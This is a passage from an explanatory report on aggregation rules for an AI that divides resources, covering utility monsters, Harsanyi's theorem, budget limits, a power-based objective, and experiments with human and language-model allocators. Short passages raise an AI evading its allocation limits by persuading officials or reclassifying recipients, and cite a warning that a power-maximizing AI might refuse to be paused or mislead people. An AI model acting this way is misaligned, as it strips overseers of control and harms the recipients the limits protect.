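for everyone, or ln uᵢ when ρ = 1. The parameter ρ sets how strongly the rule favours the worse off. At ρ = 0 the rule is the plain sum, and at 0.5 it is equivalent to the sum of square roots. At 1 it is equivalent to the product, because adding logarithms ranks divisions in the same order as multiplying. As ρ grows without limit, the division approaches the leximin one.

To find the shares, suppose person i gains eᵢ in welfare from each unit, so that uᵢ = eᵢxᵢ. One more unit for that person then adds eᵢ^(1−ρ) × xᵢ^(−ρ) to the score. In the best division this is the same for everyone, so shares are proportional to

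eᵢ^((1−ρ)/ρ)

For Ned this is always 1. For Mona it is 100 at ρ = 0.5, 1 at ρ = 1 and 0.1 at ρ = 2, and it approaches 0.01 as ρ grows. The formula matches the one for a resource multiplier, with ρ in place of η, because the rule treats linear welfare as if it were concave.

In *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026) derive a version of this formula for indivisible items such as tutoring slots. Each person can receive at most one item per round, so the AI divides the chances of getting one. With ten slots per round, even an AI that maximizes the sum has to give them to ten different people. With only one, it chooses the same person every time.

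### Priority to the worse off

The square-root rule and the isoelastic rule with parameter 2 are *prioritarian*, meaning that they give more weight to a gain in welfare when the recipient is worse off. This goes further than concave welfare functions, which only imply that a poorer person gains more welfare from the same resources.

Under the square-root rule, this priority is too weak to help Ned much. If he and Mona have 50 units of resources each, his welfare is 50 and hers is 5,000, so an extra unit of welfare counts ten times as much if it goes to him. But a unit of resources gives Mona 100 times as much welfare as it gives Ned, so the AI keeps moving resources to her until he has about one unit left. If she gained a million times as much as Ned from each unit, he would keep only 0.0001 units.

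Even this small share depends on Ned having no welfare from other sources. If he starts with a welfare of 4, his first unit adds about 0.25 to the score, while Mona's hundredth unit adds 0.5, so he gets nothing. Under the square-root rule, Ned gets nothing whenever he starts with a welfare of 1 or more. With parameter 2, the cutoff is 1,000.

The designer therefore has to choose how much priority is enough. Increasing ρ from 0.5 to 2 raises Ned's share from 1 unit to 91 and cuts total welfare by about nine-tenths.

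### The product needs a zero point

The product rule comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. It weighs changes in welfare by proportion, so doubling one person's welfare exactly makes up for halving another's. Doubling either Mona's or Ned's resources doubles that person's welfare, so they get equal shares.

Utilities inferred from choices have no common unit, which is a problem for adding them up but not for this rule. If the AI multiplies all of Mona's figures by 100, every product also grows by a factor of 100 and the best division stays the same, so Mona gains nothing by exaggerating in this way. Pardeshi and colleagues note that an AI following the rule in their setting can find the best division before it has observed how much anyone benefits.

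The drawback is that the AI ignores differences in benefit. If one patient would gain a year of life from each dose of a drug and another would gain four days, the AI would give them equal doses.

Chen and Hooker tested the product rule and three others on data about 1,000 people in Germany. They trained a model on 800 of them to predict who would repay a loan, then had a bank divide 5,000 among the other 200. Maximizing the sum favoured older applicants, whom the model generally rated as safer. The product rule treated the age groups more equally but was somewhat less efficient.

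The product rule, unlike the sum, also needs an agreed zero point. Suppose someone moves the zero on Ned's scale, so that his welfare is x + 50 instead of x. The AI then gives Mona 75 units and Ned 25. If his welfare is x + 100, she gets everything. Dolores, a commenter on the forum post *Brief Question about FAI approaches*, points out that zero has no special meaning on the scales economists use for choices between gambles.

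In bargaining, the natural zero point is what each side would get without a deal, but this favors the more powerful side. If Mona could seize 40 units without a deal and Ned none, the product rule would give her 70 and him 30.

Pardeshi and colleagues also study a rule introduced by Serge-Christophe Kolm that doesn't need a zero point. If everyone's welfare rises by the same amount, the rule ranks the options as before. In one version, the AI minimizes the sum of

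exp(−κuᵢ)

where κ sets how much the rule dislikes inequality. At κ = 0.001, Mona gets 47 units and Ned gets 53. At κ = 0.0001, she gets all 100, so this rule doesn't guarantee everyone a share.

### The worst-off person first

An AI that follows *leximin* first makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. The philosopher John Rawls defended a similar idea, that inequality is acceptable only if it improves the position of the worst-off. Ned is worse off than Mona under any equal split of resources, so the AI gives him units until their welfare is equal.

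Giving priority to the worst-off person can greatly reduce total welfare when that person is hard to help. Suppose Ned gains only 0.001 from each unit. The AI gives him 99.999 of the 100 units, and he and Mona each end up with a welfare of about 0.1, although half the budget would have given Mona 5,000. If Ned gained nothing, the AI would give everything to Mona. A tiny change in its estimate of Ned's gain per unit can therefore move almost the entire budget.

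One response is to favour the worst-off only while the loss to others is acceptable. Chen and Hooker describe a rule of this kind that Hooker and Williams proposed in 2012. With two people, the AI maximizes the lower welfare level if their levels differ by at most Δ, and counts total welfare if they differ by more. In the original hard case, where Ned gains 1 from each unit, Mona gets all 100 units if Δ is below about 9,802 and only 1 unit if Δ is higher. No value of Δ gives her an amount in between.

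Rules that weight people by rank, known as Gini rules, have the same problem here. Mona still gets everything if a unit of welfare counts 99 times as much for whoever is worse off, but she gets 1 unit if it counts 101 times as much.

### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is the main argument against all these alternatives to the sum. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, list its premises:

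1. Each person's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Society's preferences obey them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Society therefore maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities. All the weights can be positive if society also prefers any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

The most disputed axiom is *independence*: if one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of a third prospect to both doesn't change which is better (*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*).

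Mennen applies the theorem to AI in a forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Mennen assumes that the people and the AI all maximize expected utility, that the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, and that there is at least one pair of options on which everyone agrees. The AI must then maximize a weighted sum of the people's utilities. With any other objective, it could make a choice that everyone thinks is worse.

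An AI that maximizes the sum of the square roots of people's welfare can act against the wishes of everyone affected. Suppose it can give two people a welfare of 36 each or toss a coin that gives one of them 100 and the other nothing. Both care only about their expected welfare, which is 50 with the toss, so both prefer the toss. But the AI scores the safe option at 6 + 6 = 12 and either result of the toss at 10 + 0 = 10, so it picks the safe option.

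The AI could instead take the square root of each person's *expected* welfare. The toss then scores √50 + √50 = 14.1, so the AI agrees with both people. But it also ranks the toss above both possible results, which it considers equally good, and this violates independence. Once the coin has landed, the result scores only 10, so the AI would switch to the safe option if it were still available, giving both people 36 instead of the expected 50 they had wanted. To prevent this, a designer would have to bind the AI to the result of the toss.

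The conflict arises only if the AI is more cautious than the people it serves. If both people maximized the expected square root of their own welfare, they would prefer the safe option too, because it gives each of them √36, or 6, while the toss gives an average of 5. Mennen uses this point against adding a separate term for equality, arguing that people's utilities already include their aversion to risk. But someone may be willing to gamble with their own welfare and still think that an AI should be more careful with other people's.

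The theorem also doesn't specify the weights. A reply under *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* suggests multiplying a utility monster's utility by a small number so that it stops behaving like one. When welfare is linear, this can only move the solution from one corner to the other. With a weight of 1/99 on her utility, Mona still gets all 100 units, and with 1/101, Ned does. Weights alone can't make the AI prefer to give both of them a share.

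### Diamond's fair chance

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that society's preferences should satisfy independence. In his example, as Epstein and Segal describe it, a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If the government is indifferent about who ends up with the good, independence requires it to be indifferent between these two policies. Many people would prefer the coin toss because it gives B a fair chance.

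*Fairness and risk attitudes* shows that Diamond considers the coin toss better beforehand than simply choosing A, even though its result is never better. If the coin favours A, both policies have the same result, and if it favours B, the results are equally good. A defender of Harsanyi might say that being denied a fair chance is itself a harm, which the AI should include in its description of the result. The paper's answer is that this leaves open how to redescribe the results and whether anyone can do so without contradiction.

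Epstein and Segal drop independence and impose two other conditions. The first contradicts independence: if two options are equally good but people disagree about which is better for them, society must prefer a fair toss between them to either one. The second is weaker than independence: society must be indifferent between giving one of these options a chance of 1/3 and the other 2/3, and the reverse. Together with the remaining premises, these conditions lead to a quadratic rule, such as maximizing

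U₁ + U₂ + U₁U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the two people's expected utilities. If the good is worth 1 to each citizen, giving it to A scores 1, a toss with chances of 1/3 and 2/3 scores 1.22, and a fair toss scores 1.25.

Harsanyi argued in 1975 that valuing lotteries for their own sake leads to very strange policies. This objection has less force if the AI makes the same decision many times. Pardeshi and colleagues apply their rules to expected utilities partly because, over many rounds, each person's chance of getting an item becomes their average share. But if the AI allocates a single hospital bed once, the person who loses a fair lottery still gets nothing.

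### Limits on the budget

A designer can avoid the disputes over aggregation rules by keeping the sum as the objective and changing the constraints. With a guaranteed minimum of 10 units, the AI gives Ned 10 and Mona 90. Total welfare drops 9.9 percent, from 10,000 to 9,010, whereas the product rule cuts it by almost half.

The minimum reduces the total gain by at most 10 percent, however much Mona gains from each unit, because it takes only 10 percent of the budget from her. Ned's minimum also stays the same if she gains more. Under the square-root rule, his share would drop from 1 unit to 0.01 if she gained 10,000 per unit instead of 100.

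A guaranteed minimum works only if the number of people who can claim it is limited. A budget of 100 units can guarantee 10 units each to ten people, but not to eleven. If the minimum is a level of welfare instead of an amount of resources, even one person can use up the budget. Someone who gains 0.1 welfare from each unit needs all 100 units to reach a welfare of 10, so a person who is hard to help can again leave nothing for anyone else.

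A fixed share is a percentage of the budget. When the budget is 100, a 10 percent share gives Ned 10 units, the same as the minimum. As the budget grows, his share rises above the minimum, which stays at 10 units.

| Rule or limit | Ned's units, budget of 100 | Budget of 10,000 | Budget of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with no limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum with a minimum of 10 units | 10 | 10 | 10 |
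| Sum with a fixed share of 10 percent | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Sum of square roots | 1 | 99 | 9,901 |
| Product | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

At a budget of 1 million, the minimum reduces total welfare by only 0.001 percent, while the fixed share reduces it by 9.9 percent. The minimum suits someone who thinks people are only owed enough to live on, and the fixed share suits someone who thinks they should benefit from growth. The fixed share also adjusts when resources shrink. At a budget of 5, Ned gets 0.5, whereas the AI can't meet a minimum of 10. The proposal to reserve 0.01 percent of the future for humans is a fixed share for a group, so each person's part of it would shrink if the group grew.

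### No taking, and from what starting point

Another limit is to forbid the AI to take what people already hold, so that it can add to their holdings but not redistribute them. This does not protect those who hold nothing, such as newborn children and most animals. Announcing the rule in advance also gives people a reason to grab what they can before it takes effect.

A broader version forbids the AI to leave anyone with lower expected utility than they would have had without it. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* considers two agents, one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one that wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 90 percent of the universe becomes what it wants, and 0 otherwise. Without the AI they would fight, and each would have a 30 percent chance of winning. The AI can't choose paperclips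 or staples outright, because the other agent would lose its 30 percent chance. It has to prefer something like a coin toss to either of its outcomes, so this limit conflicts with expected utility theory in the same way as Diamond's example.

One suggested solution is to toss the coin before building the AI and give the AI the winner's goal. The finished AI would then maximize expected utility, and each agent would have had a 50 percent chance of winning. The commenter objects that the agents have already chosen a fair compromise, which the AI's own preferences don't reflect.

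Others in the discussion object to the starting point. A kidnapper who enjoys holding someone captive would be worse off if the AI freed the victim, so the rule would protect the kidnapper. The rule's defender answers that an AI project needs the cooperation of anyone with the power to shut it down, and those people will resist if they expect to lose. This explains why a designer might have to accept the existing distribution of power, but it doesn't make that distribution fair.

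### Who sets the limits, and whether they last

Someone has to choose the minimum, the share or the starting point. Pardeshi and colleagues say that the parameters of an aggregation rule reflect moral judgements about fairness and efficiency, and that the people affected should help to set them. They add that fairness between protected groups may require further constraints. If a company sets the limits alone, it may protect its customers and investors and neglect everyone else.

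Limits also give an AI a reason to evade them, which aggregation rules don't. An AI that uses the product rule gives Ned 50 units because that maximizes its objective. An AI that maximizes the sum gives him 10 only because the limit requires it, and it could raise total welfare by 990 if it got around the limit. With a budget of 1 million, that gain is a smaller percentage of total welfare, but it is still 990, so the AI still has a reason to evade the limit.

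The protection a limit gives therefore depends on the controls on whoever can change it. If the AI can persuade officials to lower the minimum, or reclassify Ned so that he no longer qualifies, a rule about how it divides its budget isn't enough. The designer would also have to restrict what the AI may do to change the rule or who it covers.

### Capping each person's welfare

Dolores proposes an AI that maximizes people's average welfare on a bounded scale, and claims that the bound protects against utility monsters. In the hard case, it does so only if the bound is low enough. If no one's welfare can count for more than 1,000, Mona reaches the bound with 10 units and Ned gets the other 90. If the bound is 10,000 or more, Mona still gets everything.

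A cap on each person doesn't limit a group. Ten people like Mona would use up the whole budget before any of them had more than 1,000, and Ned would again get nothing. If Mona's welfare keeps rising after 10 units, the cap also makes the AI ignore real gains, and that choice needs a moral defence.

Rescaling everyone's welfare to the same range, instead of capping it, can create a utility monster. A commenter on Dolores's post imagines two agents who want the same things, except that one also wants the number of stars in the Milky Way to be odd. Suppose this wish matters nine times as much to that agent as all the food the AI has to give. On a scale from 0 to 1, the food is then worth 0.1 to that agent and 1 to the other. If welfare is linear in food, the other agent gets all of it, although both enjoy food equally and the AI can't do anything about the stars.

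Dolores later adds a rule about new minds, to prevent the AI from replacing humanity with creatures that need few resources to satisfy. Any action must maximize both the welfare of all foreseeable minds and the welfare of those alive now. But the best action for one group is seldom the best for the other, so usually no action would qualify.

### Sharing power instead of welfare

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI should increase what people are able to do, without trying to learn what they want. For each person, it considers a wide range of possible goals and estimates the person's probability of achieving each one. A probability can't exceed 1, so nobody can dominate the total by wanting something very intensely.

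The AI squares these probabilities and adds them up. Squaring favours reliability, since two goals that a person can certainly achieve count for 2, while four that each have a 50 percent chance count for only 1. The result, X, is roughly the number of goals the person can choose to achieve. At any one moment, the AI prefers the situation with the lowest sum of

1/X

over all the people. It also dislikes large swings in people's power over time, and it maximizes "softly", which means it usually picks good actions without always insisting on the best one.

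Minimizing the sum of 1/X is the isoelastic rule with parameter 2, applied to options instead of welfare. If Mona could achieve 100 goals with each unit of resources and Ned could achieve one, the AI would again give her 9 units and him 91.

Heitzig and Potham chose this parameter partly to protect a person's last choice between two options. Taking that choice away raises the person's 1/X from 0.5 to 1. Another person who already has at least two options contributes 0.5 or less, so no number of extra options for them could make up for the loss. But this protection can fail when more than one other person gains. If three people have two options each, the sum is 1.5. If the AI takes one option from the first person and gives each of the others three more, the sum drops to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so the AI would make the change. A designer who wants nobody to lose their last choice still needs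 a separate limit.

The objective can also lead to unequal shares when power rises steeply with resources. Heitzig and Potham expect an equal split between two people in most cases, but one person can end up with everything. Suppose m units give someone 2^(m²) options, the AI has one unit to divide, and lower scores are better. An equal split gives each person 1.19 options, for a score of 1.68. Giving the whole unit to one person leaves them with two options and the other with one, for a better score of 1.5.

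The proposed objective includes only humans, so animals and digital minds would get a share only if that gave people more options. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that deciding who counts as human could be difficult. They also warn that the AI might refuse to be paused, or mislead people about one another's plans, if it expected this to increase human power overall.

In one experiment, a robot in a small grid world learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way so that a person could pass. It did so in all five training runs without being told where the person wanted to go. The grid contained only one person, so the experiment couldn't test how the robot would divide power among several.

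## How people and language models divide resources among others

Experiments can show which rules people use to divide resources, though which rule an AI ought to follow is a moral question. Economists usually run a *dictator game*, in which one person divides a sum of money between themselves and a stranger, who has to accept the result. In the standard version, people give away a little under a quarter on average. A single division can't show whether someone who gives that much cares slightly about the stranger or dislikes being too far ahead.

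### Varying the price of giving

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, separated these motives by varying the cost of giving. Their 176 subjects, volunteers from economics courses, divided tokens between themselves and another anonymous subject. A token might be worth one point if kept and two if given away, or the reverse, and each point was worth ten cents. Each subject made eight or eleven such decisions, and the experimenters paid out the result of one.

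About 43 percent of the subjects fit one of three types exactly. Andreoni and Miller assigned the rest to the closest type. The table shows the share of subjects in each type and how many of 60 tokens each type would pass on at two prices.

| Type | Exact fit | Exact or closest fit | Tokens passed if worth 1 kept, 2 passed | Tokens passed if worth 2 kept, 1 passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 23% | 47% | 0 | 0 |
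| Equalizing | 14% | 30% | 20 | 40 |
| Sum-maximizing | 6% | 22% | 60 | 0 |
| Average of actual choices | | | 19.4 | 12.7 |

The equalizers pass more tokens when each is worth relatively little to the other person, because it then takes more tokens to make the two payoffs equal. The sum-maximizers behave like an altruist with α = 1 and linear welfare, so they choose a corner, keeping everything when a token is worth more to them and giving everything away when it is worth more to the other person. When a token is worth the same to both people, every division has the same total. In that case, six of the eleven exact sum-maximizers kept everything, three split evenly, one gave everything away, and one split the smaller sum but kept the larger.

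Subjects passed 19.4 tokens on average, close to the 20 that an equalizer would pass, but most subjects weren't equalizers. If 47 percent of people pass nothing, 30 percent pass 20 and 22 percent pass 60, the average is about 19.5. A designer who fitted an AI to the average choice would therefore give it a preference that only a minority holds.

Andreoni and Miller estimated a formula for subjects who fitted a type only roughly. It amounts to the isoelastic rule with extra weight on the subject's own payoff. The rule's parameter, as defined in the previous section, was about 1.35 for subjects closest to equalizing payoffs and 0.33 for those closest to maximizing their sum.

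They also checked whether a stable objective could explain each person's choices. Someone who chooses division A when B is available shouldn't, in another decision, choose B when A would leave money to spare. Only 18 of the 176 subjects broke a rule of this kind, and only three broke one badly. In a simulation of the eight-decision version, 78 percent of subjects who chose at random broke the rules. Almost everyone therefore behaved as if they were maximizing a stable objective, at least within a single classroom session. That objective may depend on the setting. Andreoni and Miller mention two other experiments that guaranteed anonymity more strictly, in which people gave away only 9 and 15 percent on average.

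One session also tested for envy. The experimenters fixed the number of tokens each person held and let 34 subjects choose the value of a token, from nothing to ten cents. A lower value left both people with less money. Eight subjects reduced the value at least once, usually when the other person was due to get more. An AI that learned to divide money by imitating people might also learn this envious behavior.

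### Dividing between two other people

Andreoni and Miller's experiment doesn't show how a selfish subject would divide money between two strangers. An AI without an own-consumption term faces only this kind of choice, dividing resources among others. *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2007) separates the trade-off between self and others from the trade-off between others by adding a third person to the dictator game. The subject divides money among themselves and two others, at prices that vary from one decision to the next.

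Suppose someone has 100 tokens, keeps 40 and divides the other 60 between two recipients. Each token passed on is worth one point to the first recipient and two to the second. The number of tokens they keep reflects their concern for themselves, while how they divide the rest reflects how they weigh total points against equality among other people. Giving all 60 to the second recipient produces 120 points, while giving 40 to the first and 20 to the second produces 40 points for each.

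In a related working paper, *Distinguishing Social Preferences from Preferences for Altruism*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovitz fitted a formula like Andreoni and Miller's to each subject's choices. Subjects varied widely, from maximizing the total to favouring whoever had least, both when dividing between themselves and a stranger and when dividing between two strangers. But each person's trade-offs in the two cases were strongly correlated, so someone who gave up part of the total to be more equal with a stranger tended to do the same between two strangers.

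So people's dislike of inequality goes beyond disliking being behind or feeling guilty about being ahead. Removing the own-consumption term from people's preferences would also make some of them sum-maximizers and others equalizers, so a designer who wanted an AI with "human" preferences would have to choose between them.

### Sixty countries of spectators

An impartial spectator divides money between other people and receives none of it, so this role is the closest human counterpart to an AI that consumes nothing. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports a spectator experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries.

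*Fairness across the world* (2020), an early presentation of the study, describes how the researchers recruited pairs of workers online to do a job, after which one worker stood to receive $6 and the other nothing. A spectator, interviewed for the Gallup World Poll, then decided whether to redistribute the money. Each spectator faced one of three versions. In the first, luck had determined who got the $6, and in the second, performance had. In the third, redistribution had a cost, so an equal split left the workers with less in total.

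Across the world, the source of the inequality affected people's decisions much more than the cost of removing it. People disagreed mainly about luck. Those with a *meritocratic* view accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck, while *libertarians* accept both and *egalitarians* accept neither. *Fairness Across the World* finds that the meritocratic view is most common in the West and that the other two have substantial support in many countries. An earlier experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans and Norwegians differed in their views of fairness but gave efficiency about the same importance. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) adds that people in richer countries, and richer people within a country, are more meritocratic.

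These results are hard to reconcile with any of the aggregation rules in the previous section. The sum, the product and leximin depend only on how well off people end up, so they give the same division whether the $6 came from luck or from good work. Many spectators divide the money differently in the two cases. To reproduce their judgements, an AI would need to know how each person got what they have.

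Falling marginal welfare also can't explain why spectators equalize such small amounts. Suppose each worker already has $10,000 and logarithmic welfare. Splitting the $6 equally adds only 0.015 percent more welfare than giving it all to one of them. If redistribution cost even one cent, an AI that maximized total welfare would leave the money where it was. People who would pay more than that to equalize are applying a view about how to divide this particular $6, so it would be a mistake to use their answers to calculate how they would divide a country's wealth.

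### Language models as spectators

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, February 2025) tested four models from 2024 in the spectator's position. The ten test problems came from a 2007 experiment in which Herreiner and Puppe asked people to find the fairest way to divide a few goods, sometimes along with some money. Each model answered each problem 100 times. One problem has three people, three goods and 5 units of money, and gives each person's value for each good.

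| | First good | Second good | Third good |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Giving each good to whoever values it most produces the largest total. The third person gets two goods worth 95 together, the second person gets one worth 40, and the first person gets none. With the money, the total is 140. If instead each person gets one good, in order, and the second person also gets the money, everyone has 45 and the total is 135. About 55 percent of people proposed this equal division. GPT-4o proposed it in 8 percent of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never did.

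Across all ten problems, Llama most often chose the division with the largest total, which made up 31 percent of its answers. GPT-4o and Claude most often chose divisions that couldn't be improved for one person without harming another, and Gemini most often chose ones in which nobody would prefer someone else's share. People most often chose perfect equality.

Hosseini and Khanna then had the models choose from a short list of divisions. On one problem, GPT-4o had proposed the perfectly equal division once in 100 attempts without the list, and Claude had never proposed it. Given the list, both chose it more than 80 percent of the time. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it, and Gemini usually chose the division with the largest total.

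The models' explanations suggest why the format matters so much. The models often went through the goods one at a time and gave each to whoever valued it most, which is easy and tends to produce a large total. Finding the equal division requires searching through many combinations. Even when told to care about minimizing inequality, GPT-4o found it in only about 17 percent of its answers, and the other models did much worse. A model can therefore produce the sum-maximizing answer without preferring large sums. GPT-4o's answers also changed with the order of the goods or people in the prompt, which is irrelevant to fairness.

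### A leaderboard for allocators

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, October 2025) tested 20 newer models over longer periods. Each model acts as an employer who assigns mathematics problems and research questions to 12 workers, which are smaller language models of very different ability. Each simulation runs for about 100 rounds. Efficiency is the number of correct answers relative to their cost. Equality measures how evenly the model spreads the tasks, and is 1 when every worker gets the same number.

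| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 0.64 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 0.59 | 53.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.45 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.42 | 44.3 |
| Random assignment | 0.82 | 33.8 |
| Simple rule: worker with fewest tasks so far | 0.96 | 38.9 |
| Simple rule: workers with best record so far | 0.25 | 122.2 |

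Shi and colleagues rank the models by equality times efficiency. DeepSeek-V3 came first and GPT-5 last. All 20 models scored below both simple rules, and 15 scored below random assignment.

Shi and colleagues conclude from the unequal results that most of the models are strongly utilitarian, but the table doesn't support this very well. An allocator that aimed only to maximize output should have come close to the last row, but the most efficient model got little more than half as far. GPT-5 was both less equal and less efficient than DeepSeek-V3, so a different trade-off between equality and efficiency can't by itself explain the gap. Shi and colleagues also found that the models at the top of general chat rankings relied too much on the workers' initial ratings and too little on their results. In addition, the test gave the models only the last three rounds, while the rule in the last row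 used a running record.

The word "utilitarian" is also misleading here, because Shi and colleagues treat the number of tasks a worker receives as that worker's welfare. Moving a task from a weak worker to a strong one then raises output without adding to the workers' total welfare. The models were choosing between output and equality, which is a different problem from maximizing total welfare.

The wording of the instructions again changed the results. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of explanation before each decision, its equality score dropped from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. In a test of ten models, threatening penalties for inequality raised the equality score by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6.3. For Claude Sonnet 4, the threat raised the equality score by 0.23 and lowered efficiency by 17.9. Recipients can't be very sure of their shares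 if changing an allocator's instructions can shift its trade-off between equality and efficiency that far.

Neither study includes models from 2026, so neither ranking describes current systems. Most of the newer work addresses different questions, but some of it is relevant to interpreting these results.

### From choices to an objective

Andreoni and Miller could test whether each subject had a stable objective because they knew the subject's exact budget. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the classical tests assume a single agent with explicit budgets, while tests of language models use the prompt in place of a budget. If two prompts describe the same budget in different words and the model answers them differently, it isn't clear whether the model chose inconsistently or faced two different problems.

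In July 2026, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models on choices between investments for *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. The models ranked the options consistently and were all risk-averse. Their order of preference was fairly stable, but moving an option to a different place in the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly it preferred one of the other two.

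These were choices about risk, and the models answered in a single word without reasoning first. If the same is true when models divide resources, it matters most when recipients have linear welfare with nearly equal slopes, because a small change in how an AI values them can move the whole budget from one recipient to another.

Estimating mistakes separately from preferences partly solves this problem. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) fits weights for altruism and inequality alongside measures of how precisely a model chooses and how often it answers at random, so an occasional mistake need not be interpreted as a preference for inequality. The method fits these numbers separately for each model and each persona the model is told to adopt, so an altruism weight describes a model in one role and may not apply to it in another.

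Even perfectly consistent answers leave the objective uncertain outside the range tested. In the earlier example with 100·ln(1 + x) and ln(1 + x), the second person gets a share only at budgets above 99, so no number of questions about dividing $10 could distinguish that objective from one with linear welfare. The models in these studies also weren't handing out anything of value, so they may divide a real budget differently.

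### Giving a model a payoff

In other experiments, the model is one of the players. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had Google's Gemma play the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. The study estimates that Gemma dislikes each dollar of advantage over the other player as much as losing 54 cents. Giving away a dollar narrows the gap by two dollars, which is worth $1.08 to Gemma, slightly more than the dollar it gives up. Gemma's estimated preferences would therefore lead it to split a sum equally in a dictator game.

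In *Fair Like Us?* (September 2026), Han, Hosseini and colleagues reported less generous behaviour. They asked seven models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, to imagine being one of four pirates sharing a treasure, and compared their answers with those of 150 people. The models readily swapped shares when both sides gained but, unlike people, almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the person it was matched with 61 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the much smaller Phi-4.

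These results come from different models and games, so they don't contradict each other. But Hosseini and Khanna saw both patterns in one experiment. When they told a model that it was one of the recipients, it sometimes favoured itself and sometimes sacrificed its own share, even with the same goods and values. People's answers didn't change significantly when they became recipients. A person can spend the money they receive, whereas a model's payoff is a number in the prompt, from which it has to infer how a player with that payoff should act.

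Training can make the inference much more uniform. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o, each on a different explicit utility function. They worked out the best moves for each function in simple economic games, then trained the model on a small set of examples showing those moves and the reasoning behind them. The first function, *homo economicus*, depends only on the player's own payoff. The second, *homo moralis*, also depends on what the player would get if everyone acted the same way.

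To see how the two differ, suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 5. Facing a cooperator, *homo economicus* cheats. In the standard form of *homo moralis*, with weight k on what would happen if everyone did the same, cheating is worth

5(1 − k) + 1k = 5 − 4k

and cooperating is worth 3. This player therefore cooperates if k is more than 0.5.

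The training also affected answers about situations that weren't in the examples. Lu and colleagues asked about self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians. Both trained versions gave answers approving of such cars in principle. The self-interested version's answers showed less willingness to buy one when its hypothetical family would be riding in it. The moral version's answers didn't depend on who was in the car, and the original GPT-4o's answers consistently favoured others over itself.

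In a second test, the models set prices for one of two competing firms. When the prompt hinted at collusion, the original GPT-4o charged close to a monopoly price, the self-interested version charged less, and the moral version charged least. When the prompt stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the price theory predicts for rivals, and the moral version charged well below that. The original model's prices changed most between the two prompts, and the moral version's changed least. A trained utility function made behaviour less sensitive to wording, which none of the prompts in the other studies did.

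Neither version is the altruist this report discusses. Even *homo moralis* values only its own payoffs, real or imagined, and cooperates because it would do badly if everyone cheated. Lu and colleagues could presumably have used the same method with the sum of other people's payoffs, but they didn't test whether the result would be as stable.

Their work does show that designers can put an own-payoff term into a system that consumes nothing, since the payoffs in these games buy the model nothing. A person's u(c) flattens as their needs are met, but the shape of this term depends on the training examples. If those examples reward every extra dollar equally, the term never flattens. If an AI with such a term controlled an actual budget of 100 units and kept 40, the recipients would have 60 to share, whether or not the AI had any use for the 40 it kept.
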